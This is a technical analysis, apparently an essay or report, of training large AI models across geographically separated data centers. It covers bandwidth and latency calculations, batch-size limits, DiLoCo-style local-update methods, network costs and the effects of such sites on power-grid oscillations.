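In October 2025, Epoch AI published a detailed design for data parallelism over long distances. The goal was to find enough power for a 10 GW training run, not to make the load steadier. The design places data centers near 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with roughly 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity, and connects them with a 4,800 km ring of fiber. The data centers would hold about 3.7 million chips in total.

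The hypothetical model has 72 trillion weights, of which 4 trillion are active for any one token. It trains on 2,000 trillion tokens in 100 days, with 1.1 billion tokens in each batch:

number of steps = 2,000 trillion ÷ 1.1 billion ≈ 1.8 million

time per step = 100 days ÷ 1.8 million ≈ 4.8 seconds

Epoch AI allows synchronization to add at most 5% to the training time, which is about 240 ms per step. It assumes that the chips do nothing else while they synchronize. This is pessimistic, because part of the synchronization could overlap with computation.

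To combine the gradients, the sites cut them into 23 pieces and pass the pieces around the ring in both directions, adding their own numbers as they go. Each link carries roughly one full copy of the gradient in each direction. The time this takes is:

synchronization time = bits to send ÷ bandwidth + propagation delay

With 16 bits per weight, the sites send about 1.15 petabits, or 1.15 million billion bits. The links carry 6 petabits per second (Pbps), and light takes about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometer through fiber:

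(72 trillion × 16 bits) ÷ 6 Pbps + 4,800 km × 5 microseconds per km

= 192 ms + 24 ms = 216 ms

Epoch AI rounds this to 220 ms, about 4.5% of a step, which would make a 100-day run four or five days longer. The switching equipment adds less than a millisecond in total, and resending damaged data adds about one millisecond more.

Most of the delay comes from the amount of data, so the links need 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a major transatlantic cable. Hollow-core fiber, in which light travels faster, would save only about 8 ms.

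### Can the batch be that large?

Each step takes 4.8 seconds only because the batch is so large. A larger batch gives a more accurate gradient, so the model needs fewer steps. Beyond a certain point, called the critical batch size, extra tokens improve the gradient very little. Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, gives a standard formula for the steps and tokens that a model needs to reach a chosen level of quality:

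(steps ÷ minimum steps − 1) × (tokens ÷ minimum tokens − 1) = 1

The critical batch size is the minimum number of tokens divided by the minimum number of steps. At that size, a run needs twice the minimum of both. With a batch a tenth as large, it needs 10% more tokens than the minimum but eleven times the minimum steps.

Epoch AI took its batch size from a formula by Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*:

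critical batch size = 0.0471 × (training tokens)^0.462 sequences of 2,048 tokens

For 2,000 trillion tokens, this gives about 1.1 billion tokens per batch. However, Bergsma and colleagues fitted the formula to runs with less than 0.6 trillion tokens, so Epoch AI extrapolated it to more than 3,000 times as much data. The gap in model size is even bigger, since the largest model in those runs had 3.3 billion weights. That may matter less, because Zhang, Morwani and colleagues found in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (2024) that the critical batch size depends mainly on the amount of data.

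A recent run offers some support. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a 400-billion-weight model trained on 17 trillion tokens, with a batch that reached 134 million tokens. The formula gives about 125 million for that much data. The run had no sudden jumps in error, but a single run can't show how many tokens a smaller batch would have saved.

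The largest usable batch also depends on the optimizer, the method that turns gradients into changes to the weights. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026) reports that two newer optimizers maintained quality with batches of up to 100 million tokens, while results with the widely used AdamW got worse. Many modern models can also use larger batches because they consist mostly of "experts", blocks of weights that each process only a small share of the tokens, so each expert's effective batch is much smaller. Epoch AI's batch is still eleven times the largest that Khona and colleagues tested.

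Other formulas give very different answers. Zhang and colleagues define critical batch size more strictly, allowing only 20% extra data, and their formula gives about 360 million tokens for Epoch AI's run. Schaipp compares formulas for the optimal batch size, which gives the best model from a fixed amount of data. Extended to 2,000 trillion tokens of data, Schaipp's own formula gives a batch size of about 310 million tokens, one from Bergsma and colleagues gives about 45 million, and one from the Chinese lab DeepSeek gives 2.9 billion.

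Schaipp also estimates that batches within about a factor of two of the optimum waste no more than 5% of the computing. If 310 million is right, a batch of 1.1 billion would be well outside that range. Schaipp's data come from AdamW, so a newer optimizer might allow a larger batch.

The 5% budget for synchronization doesn't include this waste. By the standard formula, a single site with a batch of 110 million tokens would need 45% fewer tokens than a split run with a batch of 1.1 billion. In practice the difference would probably be smaller, because even at a single site it would be hard to divide such a small batch among millions of chips and finish each step in under half a second.

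### What happens with smaller batches

The table keeps Epoch AI's model, data, network length and 100-day schedule, and changes only the batch size.

| Tokens per batch | Time per step | 5% budget | Bandwidth needed | Slowdown at 6 Pbps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 billion | 4.75 s | 238 ms | 5.4 Pbps | 4.5% |
| 360 million | 1.56 s | 78 ms | 21 Pbps | 14% |
| 110 million | 0.475 s | 23.8 ms | No bandwidth is enough | 45% |

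With a batch ten times smaller, the whole time budget is slightly less than the 24 ms light needs to travel the length of the ring. At 6 Pbps, the 100-day run would take about 145 days, or about 123 days if the chips could keep computing during half of the synchronization time.

A shorter ring would help only if the links were also much faster. With 1,000 km of fiber, the smallest batch would still need about 61 Pbps, but Epoch AI calculates that all the servers at its smallest site could send only 44 Pbps in total. Because each site has two neighbors, even the middle case would use about 43 Pbps at that site, leaving almost nothing for traffic between its own buildings. Separate network devices could take over part of the work.

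Synchronization also takes longer when a model has more total weights for each active weight, meaning a weight used for a given token. Epoch AI's model has 18 times as many total weights as active ones, but the ratio for the larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* is 33. With that ratio and the same 4 trillion active weights, Epoch AI's model would have about 131 trillion weights. Synchronization would take 372 ms, or 7.8% of a step, and meeting the 5% budget would require nearly 10 Pbps.

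A developer could address that by adding bandwidth, but a small critical batch size is harder to overcome. It sets a minimum number of synchronizations, and each one must wait for light to cross the network. A developer planning a large split run should therefore test large batches with its own model and optimizer before ordering the fiber.

### NVIDIA's test over 1,000 km

In 2025, NVIDIA tested synchronous training over a long distance with Nemotron-4, a model with 340 billion weights. It first trained the model on 3,072 chips in one Chicago data center, then with 1,536 chips there and 1,536 in Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 km away. The split run achieved over 96% of the single-site throughput. The share of the chips' theoretical computing power that went into training fell from 51% to 49%.

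NVIDIA reduced the traffic between the sites by combining the gradients in stages. The chips at each site first added up their gradients, so that each chip held the site's total for a small slice of the model. They then exchanged these totals with the other site and shared the results with the other chips at their own site. NVIDIA also split the long-distance traffic into chunks and sent them while the chips were still computing.

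The test shows that distance alone doesn't rule out synchronous training. However, it used only two sites, and its chips would have drawn only about 2 MW at the 0.7 kilowatts per chip that Jensen and colleagues assume. NVIDIA doesn't report the batch size or the link's bandwidth, so it is hard to predict the slowdown for a larger run. The company also sells the chips and networking equipment for such systems.

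A round trip between the two sites took 21 ms, about twice as long as Epoch AI's figure of 5 microseconds per kilometer implies for 1,000 km. Real fiber routes are rarely straight, and network equipment adds some delay. If Epoch AI's ring were slower by the same factor, synchronization would take about 242 ms, or 5.1% of a step. That barely exceeds the budget with the largest batch, but synchronization would take up a much larger share of each step with a smaller batch.

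A simulation by the fiber maker Corning had a much worse result. Papavasileiou, Prabhakar and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap*, used the same basic formula for message time to model 8,192 chips in two data centers. With the data centers 1,000 km apart, training a 175-billion-weight model on H100 chips took about 26 times as long as at 0.3 km. They conclude that the best distance is 10 to 100 km.

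The difference probably comes from how the chips synchronize. In Corning's simulation, they synchronize layer by layer, so they incur the long-distance delay many times in each step. Doubling the bandwidth in a smaller version of the simulation hardly helped, which also suggests that the repeated delay was the main problem. NVIDIA's measured result is better evidence of what well-designed software can do, but the simulation shows how badly a split run could perform if a developer ran its existing software over a longer distance without adapting it.

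### The cost of the network

Epoch AI estimates that its network would cost about $410 million. Its unit prices give the following breakdown:

| Part | Quantity | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Underground installation | 4,800 km | $256 million |
| Fiber and casing | 120 pairs of fibers along the whole route | $33 million |
| Network switches | About 240 at each of 23 sites | $117 million |

Installation makes up more than half of the total, and it costs the same however much data the fiber carries. Increasing the bandwidth from 6 to 21 Pbps would therefore less than double the total, to about $790 million.

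However, the estimate leaves out the transceivers, which turn electrical signals into light and back. Each link would carry about 7,500 channels, and each channel would need a transceiver at each end, so the whole network would need about 345,000. At an assumed $5,000 each, they would cost $1.7 billion, four times Epoch AI's total for everything else.

The estimate also excludes amplifiers, which Epoch AI expects to cost another $2.4 million to $4.8 million. That seems low for 120 pairs of fibers. If the figure is for a single pair, amplifiers for all 120 would cost about $290 million to $580 million.

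With all these additions, the network would cost up to $2.7 billion, only about 1% of the $240 billion that Epoch AI estimates for the data centers and their server racks. *GeoPipe* calls dedicated high-bandwidth networks between data centers impractical and assumes that operators will share slower links. That may be true for a company that rents chips in several places, but a developer building gigawatts of its own capacity could afford a dedicated network.

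### Splitting the 1 GW example site

Suppose a developer builds the 1 GW example site as two 500 MW halves, 1,000 km apart. If the model and data shrink in line with Epoch AI's assumptions, the model has about 26 trillion weights, the batch is about 700 million tokens and a step takes about 8 seconds. With the 21 ms round trip that NVIDIA measured, the link would need about 1.1 Pbps to keep the slowdown below 5%.

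That takes 22 fiber pairs. At the prices above, the fiber, switches, transceivers and amplifiers would cost about $80 million to $90 million, or less than 0.3% of a $32 billion site. The estimate doesn't include what the developer would lose by building and staffing two sites instead of one.

A batch ten times smaller would raise the required bandwidth to about 21 Pbps. This is feasible because a single link has much less delay than Epoch AI's ring, and each half would have thousands of racks to send the data. If the halves were only 100 km apart, they would need about 11 Pbps. Splitting one large site in two is technically much easier than joining 23 sites across the eastern United States.

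### Broken links and missing sites

Epoch AI warns that long-distance links add new points of failure. Connecting the sites in a ring gives some protection, because they still form a line if one link breaks. If the software adapts quickly, the sites can combine their gradients along that line in almost the same time. A second break would divide them into two groups that could no longer exchange gradients. A run split between two sites has no second route unless the developer pays for one.

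Whole sites can fail too. If each of 23 sites were available 99% of the time and they failed independently, all of them would be available at once only 79% of the time. A synchronous run that needed every site would therefore stop often. With data parallelism, the run can continue without a missing site because the others still have the full model. They can take over its share of the batch or use a slightly smaller batch until it returns. In Epoch AI's design, losing one site would remove about 3% to 8% of the computing power.

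Checkpointing becomes more complicated because every site must restart from the same step. If one site loaded older weights, its gradients would not match the model the others were training. A returning site can copy the current state from a neighboring site. At 16 bytes per weight, a common requirement for the model and optimizer state, the copy would take about 1.5 seconds over a 6 Pbps link. Loading the state into millions of chips and restarting the job would probably take longer.

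### Uneven sites

The largest site in Epoch AI's design is more than twice the size of the smallest, which is manageable if each site gets the right share of the batch. Unexpected slowness is harder to handle. If one site takes 10% longer than planned, all the others wait nearly half a second at every step, more than twice the synchronization time. The developer needs software that measures each site's speed and adjusts its share.

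The same software could help when a grid operator restricts a site's power. If a site had to cut its use in half, the developer could give it about half as many tokens from the next step onward. The run would slow by a few percent, whereas the same restriction on a single campus would slow it by about half.

### Permits for the fiber

Epoch AI expects the permits for fiber across state lines to be complicated. Its design also needs construction permits, workers and materials at 23 sites under different local rules. If the fiber were delayed, each site could run smaller jobs in the meantime, but the large run for which the developer built the sites would be postponed.

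A developer could avoid much of the digging by leasing dark fiber, which is cable that companies have laid but don't use. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) cites an analysis suggesting that the largest cloud companies could synchronize training over the vast amount of dark fiber in the United States. The 22 pairs for the two-part example site would use about 15% of a standard 288-strand cable. Epoch AI's network would need 83% of such a cable along its entire route, so its developer would more likely have to lay new fiber and wait for permits.

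## Training with rare or asynchronous exchange between sites

Exchanging gradients at every step requires thousands of terabits per second between sites, and is impractical over long distances if the model needs small batches. Local-update training eases both problems by having each site train its own copy of the model for many steps and combining the sites' weights only occasionally. The resulting model differs from one trained at a single site and may be worse, so a developer has to weigh that risk against the savings on the network.

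### How DiLoCo works

The best-known method of this kind is DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication). Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) adapted it from federated learning, in which phones train a shared model while their users' data stays private.

At the start of a round, every site has the same shared weights. Each site takes H ordinary training steps on its own data without contacting the others. It then works out how far its weights have moved, and the sites average these changes. An outer optimizer applies the average to the shared weights with momentum, which means that each update also continues partly in the direction of earlier ones. For K sites, one round is:

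wᵢ ← w, followed by H training steps at site i

Δ ← (1 ÷ K) × sum of (w − wᵢ) over all sites

b ← μ × b + Δ

w ← w − η × (Δ + μ × b)

Each arrow assigns a new value to the symbol on its left. The shared weights are w, and wᵢ is site i's own copy. Δ is the average change, b is the momentum built up over past rounds, and μ sets how much of that momentum carries over. The outer learning rate, η, scales the whole update. Douillard and colleagues used 0.9 for μ and 0.7 for η.

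Suppose two sites start with a weight of 1.00 and finish the first round at 0.98 and 0.94. The average is 0.96, so Δ is 0.04, and b, which starts at zero, also becomes 0.04. The new shared weight is 1.00 − 0.7 × (0.04 + 0.9 × 0.04) ≈ 0.947, which is slightly further from the starting weight than the average is. Plain averaging without momentum performed poorly in their tests.

Most of those tests used a model with 150 million weights and eight workers, each standing in for a site, that exchanged their changes to the model every 500 steps. DiLoCo reached a perplexity of 15.02 (lower means the model predicts text better), against 15.30 for ordinary training with the same data and computing. A single worker that processed the same data in eight times as many smaller steps reached 14.72 but took eight times as long. Perplexity was 2.9% higher with 1,000 steps between exchanges than with 50.

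### Bandwidth for a 72-trillion-weight model

Epoch AI's 10 GW design has 72 trillion weights and takes 4.8 seconds per step. If its sites exchanged 16 bits per weight every 500 steps, and the transfer could use all the time in between, the links would need:

data per exchange = 72 trillion × 16 bits ≈ 1.15 petabits

time between exchanges = 500 × 4.8 s = 2,400 s, or 40 minutes

bandwidth = 1.15 petabits ÷ 2,400 s ≈ 0.48 terabits per second (Tbps)

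This is 12,500 times less than the 6,000 Tbps in the every-step design. A factor of 500 comes from exchanging less often. The remaining factor of 25 comes from sending data while the chips compute, so a transfer can take the whole interval between exchanges instead of about a fifth of a second per step.

One pair of fibers in Epoch AI's design carries about 50 Tbps, so 0.48 Tbps would use about 1% of a pair. Even if the chips stopped and waited for each exchange, 9.6 Tbps would keep the slowdown to 5%. The delay from distance hardly matters, since the sites incur it only once every 40 minutes. With batches of 110 million tokens, no bandwidth was enough when the sites exchanged data at every step, but with rare exchange, a transfer fully overlapped with computation would need about 5 Tbps. Dividing such small batches among millions of chips would still be difficult.

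### Memory and stale weights

The 0.48 Tbps figure assumes that each site has enough memory for extra copies of the model. Ordinary training with the AdamW optimizer stores three numbers per weight, and DiLoCo adds two more, for the shared weights and the outer momentum. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) puts the increase in memory at 66%.

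For 72 trillion weights at four bytes per number, the two extra copies take up 576 terabytes at every site. An average site in Epoch AI's design has about 160,000 chips, so spreading the copies evenly would take 3.6 gigabytes per chip, compared with the 80 gigabytes of memory on an H100. The site also has to store the changes it is sending, but ordinary server memory can hold much of this data until the chips need it.

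Stale weights are a harder problem. Each site takes another 500 steps during a 40-minute transfer, so the average that arrives is 500 steps out of date. Kale, Douillard and Donchev (2025), in *Eager Updates For Overlapped Communication and Computation in DiLoCo*, tested this kind of overlap between training and transfer with two workers. When they simply applied the average a round late, a 500-million-weight model's loss (its prediction error on unseen text) rose from 2.67 to 3.01, even though each round was only 30 steps.

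In their improved version, each site applies its own latest change at once and adds the other site's change a round late. Loss rose by only about 2% as the interval grew from 30 to 500 steps. A model with a billion weights finished with a loss of 2.46 after 250 billion tokens, compared with 2.45 for ordinary training.

Overlap has failed in other tests. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) describes two training runs, each of a model with 1.5 billion weights, in which the workers exchanged the whole model at once and received the result five steps late. Both runs became unstable and failed, one after about 900 steps and the other after about 500. Douillard, Donchev and colleagues succeeded with similar delays, but they exchanged the model in small fragments, which *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* identifies as crucial for stability.

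A developer with its own fiber has little reason to take this risk. If the sites exchanged every weight once every 24 steps, they would need about 10 Tbps, or up to twice that depending on how they passed the data around. That still fits on one fiber pair. Waiting 500 steps between exchanges makes more sense for people who train over ordinary internet connections.

### Tests with up to 10 billion weights

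Streaming DiLoCo modifies the original algorithm in three ways. The sites exchange a few layers of the model at a time on a staggered schedule, which lowers peak bandwidth. They keep training while those layers are in transit. They also round the change in each weight to four bits before sending it, but average the changes at full precision.

Douillard, Donchev and colleagues tested this method with two workers on models of up to 4 billion weights. At 1 billion weights and 30 steps between exchanges, the loss was 2.48, against 2.49 for ordinary training. In a longer run on 250 billion tokens with 100 steps between exchanges, both methods reached 2.45, although workers using the tested method exchanged 400 times less data. The team advises against overlapping a transfer with more than five steps.

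Two workers are an easy case. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) varied the number of workers from one to eight, with 30 steps between exchanges and settings tuned separately for each combination. The table shows the difference in loss between DiLoCo and ordinary training. Negative numbers mean DiLoCo did better.

| Weights in model | 1 worker | 2 workers | 4 workers | 8 workers |
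|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |

DiLoCo does worse with more workers and better with larger models. Charles and colleagues fitted formulas to these results and used the formulas to choose settings for models with 4 and 10 billion weights. As they had predicted, DiLoCo with two workers beat ordinary training at both sizes. It also tolerated larger batches, which is useful for a run with millions of chips.

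In the table's one-worker column, DiLoCo involves no exchange and is just ordinary training with a periodic extra momentum step. *Smoothing DiLoCo with Primal Averaging for Faster Training of LLMs* (2025) calls this version Step-K Nesterov. A developer with one large site could use it too, so the fairest way to measure how much splitting hurts training is to compare DiLoCo with one worker to DiLoCo with several. For the largest model in the table, the gap is about 0.3% with two workers and 1.5% with eight.

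In *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?*, Acker, Becker and colleagues (2025) applied the method to a small open-source training program. Their DiLoCo model was worse than one trained the ordinary way, and further training after the main run did not close the gap, according to later work by Google DeepMind. Good results appear to depend on careful tuning.

### Letting sites run without waiting

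The methods above still require every site to wait for the slowest one. Google DeepMind removed this requirement in April 2026 with Decoupled DiLoCo, described in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026). Each group of chips, called a learner, trains continuously, while a separate coordinator running on ordinary processors holds the shared weights.

The team divided the model into 24 fragments. At each step, the coordinator collects one fragment from the learners that are ready, combines their versions and sends back the result, which arrives about two steps after the exchange began. Every fragment therefore gets an update once in 24 steps. Learners that have processed more data count for more:

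learner's weight in the average = tokens processed × (tokens processed ÷ steps taken)

Both quantities cover the time since the learner last updated that fragment. The second factor favors learners that used larger batches, because their changes are less noisy.

Directly averaging the changes from many learners gives a result that is too short, because the changes point in nearly perpendicular directions. The average of eight equally long changes is only about 35% as long as each one. The team instead averages the lengths and directions separately for most of the model. With 16 learners, this raised the average score on text benchmarks from 52.7 to 54.5.

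Complete independence also has a drawback. In one experiment, the team trained a model with 2 billion weights on two generations of Google's chips, which ran at different speeds, and compared three rules for the coordinator.

| When the coordinator combines a fragment | Useful work | Text score | Image score |
|---|---|---|---|
| After all eight learners report | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| As soon as one learner reports | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
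| After a short extra wait for others | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

The short wait recovers almost all of the lost quality without idling any chips, because the learners continue training in the meantime.

The most compute-intensive comparison used a 5-billion-weight model trained on 1 trillion tokens. With eight learners, Decoupled DiLoCo scored 69.8 on text and 58.8 on images, against 70.1 and 58.7 for ordinary training. Results were also close for models with up to 9 billion weights and for two "expert" models with 2.8 and 3.8 billion active weights. After light further training, the 5-billion-weight model was worse on a general-knowledge test (18.6 against 21.4) but much better at math (35.4 against 23.8). Differences that large in both directions could easily be due to chance.

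The team then simulated the failure rate of 1.2 million chips, assuming that each chip fails about once a year. Decoupled DiLoCo used 88% of the available chip time for useful work. Google DeepMind's announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), compares this with 27% for ordinary training, but that baseline halts whenever hardware fails. A better version of ordinary training, which drops the failed chips and continues, reached 58%.

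In a test over real distances, the team trained a model with 12 billion weights on eight learners in four regions of the United States. The links carried only 2 to 5 gigabits per second, yet the run was about as fast as one with all the learners in the same data center. Ordinary training over those links was 10 to 20 times slower. The team calls that comparison "somewhat contrived", since a developer planning a large run would reserve more bandwidth. With a suitable link, NVIDIA's run between Chicago and Virginia kept 96% of its single-site speed.

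A synchronous run can also continue after losing a site, but it has to pause while the returning site copies the current state. With Decoupled DiLoCo, the other learners keep training during the copy, which would suit a developer whose sites face power restrictions. In the team's tests, learners joined and left during training without lowering the final scores.

### Energy used to reach a given accuracy

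Waiting wastes energy as well as time, because idle chips still draw power. In *PowerScale*, published in July, Mehboob and Zink (2026) measured how much energy a run split across sites needs to reach a fixed accuracy. Their system groups sites that are close together and have similar amounts of available power. Sites within a group wait for one another at each exchange. Each group then sends its combined update to a global coordinator without waiting for other groups, and does so less often as training stabilizes.

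Mehboob and Zink simulated 100 sites at distances of 100 to 10,000 miles. PowerScale used 3.9 times less energy to train a small image classifier to 94% accuracy than a system in which every site reported to one coordinator each round. It took about as long as PowerTrip, an earlier system that chooses which sites take part, but used about 2.4 times less energy. For a small model that predicts the next character in Shakespeare's works, PowerScale used only 1.65 times less energy than the single-coordinator system and 1.15 times less than PowerTrip.

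These savings would not carry over to a well-designed run on a large model. PowerScale mostly saves energy that chips use while communicating and waiting, so it could cut energy use 3.9-fold only if this overhead made up roughly three quarters of the original total. In Epoch AI's every-step design, synchronization takes about 4.5% of each step. If the chips drew 30% of full power during that time, as Mehboob and Zink assume, synchronization would use less than 2% of the energy. An algorithm that needed 5% more computation to reach the same quality would add more energy use than PowerScale could save in that design.

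The experiments are more informative about which sites should wait for each other. Letting the groups run independently used 32% less energy than making sites wait both within and between groups. When sites within a group also stopped waiting, energy use rose by 6% because their models diverged and needed more training. Mehboob and Zink did not test current types of language model or compare PowerScale with DiLoCo.

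### Reinforcement learning

After a model has learned from text, developers use reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning. The model writes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and training makes the better attempts more likely. Much of this work is easier to spread across sites than the initial training.

A site needs only a copy of the model to write attempts. Its chips have to work closely together, but they don't exchange gradients with other sites or depend on what those sites are writing. They send back only text and scores. At four bytes per token, a 30,000-token attempt takes up 120 kilobytes. The chips that update the weights still have to combine their gradients, so a developer would probably keep them at one site or connect them with fast links.

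New weights must also reach the sites that write attempts, but they travel in one direction and can arrive late. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), attempts often come from a version of the model that is two to five updates old. The training chips then process the attempts again with the current weights, which adds some computation. Sending the weights of the 26-trillion-weight model in the two-site example, at 16 bits each, would take about 8 seconds over a 50 Tbps fiber pair.

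The company Prime Intellect used this approach to train INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights. More than 800 computers wrote attempts, using four times as much computing as the computers that updated the weights, so about 80% of the work needed little synchronization. The share was this high partly because the company discarded groups of attempts that all got the same score, since these give the model nothing to learn from. Prime Intellect trained a larger successor, INTELLECT-3, with the same kind of delayed updates but at one site.

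### The cost of a small loss in quality

The main objection to local-update training is that nobody has published a test of it at close to frontier scale. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet had used about a thousandth of the computing used for models such as Grok 4. One of those runs trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, using DiLoCo with 100 steps between exchanges. It took about 6 × 10²² calculations. By the usual estimate of six calculations per active weight per token, Google DeepMind's test of a 5-billion-weight model took half as many, and Epoch AI's 10 GW run would take 800,000 times as many as INTELLECT-1.

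Covenant AI trained a larger model, Covenant-72B, over the internet. It has 72 billion weights, a thousandth as many as the model in Epoch AI's design. The developers used SparseLoCo, a relative of DiLoCo that sends only part of each change to the weights. Decoupled DiLoCo cites a 2026 paper on Covenant-72B by Lidin and colleagues.

Making up for a loss 1% higher than normal can take a lot of computing. When Charles and colleagues trained models in the ordinary way, the one with 2.4 billion weights took about 3.4 times as much computing as the one with 1.3 billion, and its loss was 5.4% lower. At that rate, lowering loss by 1% takes about 24% more computing. Compared with one worker, DiLoCo would then need about 6% more computing with two workers and 38% more with eight. Epoch AI, using the same study, puts the penalty for eight workers at 50%.

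The penalty could be larger for frontier models. Training cannot remove the part of a model's loss that comes from the inherent unpredictability of text. As a model improves, the avoidable part shrinks, and each further 1% reduction in total loss takes more computing. If loss fell half as fast as it did between those two models, a 1% reduction would take about 55% more computing instead of 24%.

Supporters of DiLoCo can fairly reply that the gap in loss has narrowed as models have grown. With eight workers, it fell from 3.9% to 1.1% over a 70-fold increase in model size. Longer training may also help. In the Decoupled DiLoCo tests on a 2-billion-weight model, ordinary training scored higher on text after 26 billion tokens (55.1 against 54.4) but slightly lower after 1.3 trillion (64.5 against 64.9). If these trends continue, the penalty could disappear before models reach frontier size, but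 the trends would have to hold over a far larger range than anyone has tested publicly.

The computing required also rises with the number of sites. Epoch AI extends its estimate to 10,000 small participants and gets a sixfold increase. The same rule gives about 1.8 times as much computing for 23 sites and 1.15 times for two. A developer who splits one large campus in two therefore faces a much smaller penalty than a volunteer network, and can exchange weights far more often.

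Even so, the extra computing could cost more than DiLoCo saves on fiber. For the 1 GW example site, 6% to 15% more computing would be worth about $1.9 billion to $4.8 billion of a $32 billion investment, while the link for exchanging gradients at every step would cost $80 million to $90 million. If that link is available and the model trains well with large batches, the developer should exchange gradients at every step. DiLoCo is more attractive when fiber permits would delay the run, when small batches make every-step exchange too slow, or when sites are likely to drop out.

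A developer can measure the loss in model quality before building a second site. The loss depends on how often the groups of chips exchange weights and how late the updates arrive, regardless of the distance between the groups. Engineers could therefore split the chips in one data center into two groups, restrict the exchange between them, and compare the result with an ordinary run.

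## Checking whether splitting a run calms the grid

Epoch AI lists grid stability as one reason to split a run, because larger loads create larger risks. Smaller sites cause less disturbance at each connection point. But sites hundreds of kilometers apart can act on the same oscillation modes, so the effect on the wider grid depends on where the sites are and whether they pause at the same time.

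### Larger and more scattered sites in simulation

Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, tested the effects of site size and location. They added data centers to two grid models, one of the western grid with 179 connection points and 60.8 GW of demand, and one of the northeastern grid with 140 connection points and 27.7 GW.

In the basic case, each data center draws 1 GW, of which 800 MW is steady. One large training job accounts for 90% of the fluctuating part, and smaller jobs make up the rest. The large job's power falls by an average of 30% during pauses. Ko and Zhu picked its step rate at random between 0.5 and 1.5 Hz and let individual steps vary in length by about 10%.

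In the western model, the researchers replaced seven sites with three larger ones. The oscillations grew, especially in places that had been fairly calm, although the increase near 1 Hz was moderate. The paper gives the size of the larger sites as both 2.3 and 3.3 GW, but only 2.3 GW fits the stated total of 7 GW. We would expect some growth even with the same total, because the jobs at different sites were independent. By the square-root rule, the typical combined swing of three sites is then about 1.5 times that of seven.

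Ko and Zhu expected seven sites close together to cause larger oscillations than seven spread across the grid, but the scattered sites caused larger ones. Oscillations grew at about 1.2 Hz and also near 0.5 and 0.8 Hz, partly because some of the scattered sites were close to a mode at 0.85 Hz.

That result depends on where the cluster was. Ko and Zhu placed it in a zone that avoided the connection points most involved in the model's unstable modes, and a more sensitive zone might have reversed the outcome. The result also depends on step length, because the scattered sites did not excite the 0.85 Hz mode when all the large jobs ran at 0.95 to 1.05 Hz. Clustering also had a drawback, since one clustered simulation stopped when the voltage at a connection point fell to 84% of normal.

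In the northeastern model, Ko and Zhu tested only scattered sites. The largest frequency swing was about 0.1 Hz, half that of the basic western case, because the northeastern model's unstable modes were much slower than most of the training steps.

None of these cases is a split training run, because every site ran its own jobs. The unstable modes are also unrealistic. Their oscillations grow after any disturbance, whereas NERC's *Interconnection Oscillation Analysis* (2019) found average damping ratios of 9% to 16% for the main modes of the three American grids. The simulated swings are therefore a poor guide to the size of real ones, but the comparison between locations is still useful.

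### Adding up the sites

A simple sum explains both results and extends them to split runs:

push on a mode = size of the sum, over all sites, of b × A × e^(iφ)

A is the amplitude of a site's swing, and φ is the point it has reached in its cycle. The factor e^(iφ) turns each site's contribution into an arrow pointing in the direction φ, so contributions can add or cancel. b is how strongly a swing at that site drives the mode.

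b can be negative because generators on two sides of a grid move in opposite directions. WECC's *Modes of Inter-Area Power Oscillations in the Western Interconnection* (2021), a study from the body that oversees reliability on the western grid, calls the dividing line a node. Near a node, b is close to zero. In the most widespread western mode, at 0.35 to 0.45 Hz, Alberta swings against British Columbia and the northern United States, which swing against the southern states. b would therefore have opposite signs at sites in Washington and Arizona, but the same sign at sites in Alberta and Arizona, which are farther apart.

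If a developer splits the 1 GW example site into two 500 MW sites, each has half of the original 155 MW amplitude, or 77.5 MW. The table shows their combined push for b = 1 and b = −1.

| Timing of the two sites | Both b = 1 | One b = 1, the other b = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| In phase | 155 MW | 0 MW |
| Half a cycle apart | 0 MW | 155 MW |
| Drifting independently | Typically 110 MW, at times 155 MW | Typically 110 MW, at times 155 MW |

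A split run can never push a mode harder than the whole run would at the most sensitive of its locations, but it can easily push harder than the whole run would at a less sensitive one. At a location with b = 0.2, the whole run would push the mode with 31 MW. Moving half of it to a location with b = 1 would raise the push to 93 MW if the halves were in phase. Splitting probably had the same effect at Ko and Zhu's scattered sites.

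Past oscillations suggest that b varies widely. NERC describes a 2005 event in which a faulty valve at a plant in Alberta caused a 20 MW swing, which grew to 200 MW on the lines between California and Oregon. In 2016, a 200 MW swing at a nuclear plant in Mississippi caused a swing of only about 40 MW on a line between New York and New England. The comparison is rough because the grids were different.

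A developer could use these differences by placing more of a run where b is small. Ko and Zhu (2026), in *Grid-Aware Assessment of Forced Oscillations from Spatially Distributed Large Loads*, tested this with seven sites on a model of the Australian grid. Equal swings at every site moved the grid's frequency by 0.034 to 0.050 Hz. Shifting the same total swing toward less sensitive locations cut the movement to about 0.02 Hz.

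*Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* directly tests the effect of timing. When two data centers in the same area were in phase, the voltage oscillation was about twice as large as with one. When they were half a cycle apart, it fell to about 3% of the oscillation from one site. These results agree with the column for equal b.

Real grids respond with delays and in several modes, so the oscillations caused by sites in different areas may partly reinforce or cancel each other. In the same study, the grid's responses to two distant sites were 57° out of phase for one pair and 152° for another. If the sites in each pair had equal effects, the combined oscillation would be 88% as large as with both at one location for the first pair, and 24% as large for the second. The results also varied across the grid, so a split that calmed one area could disturb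 another.

### A synchronous split on one grid

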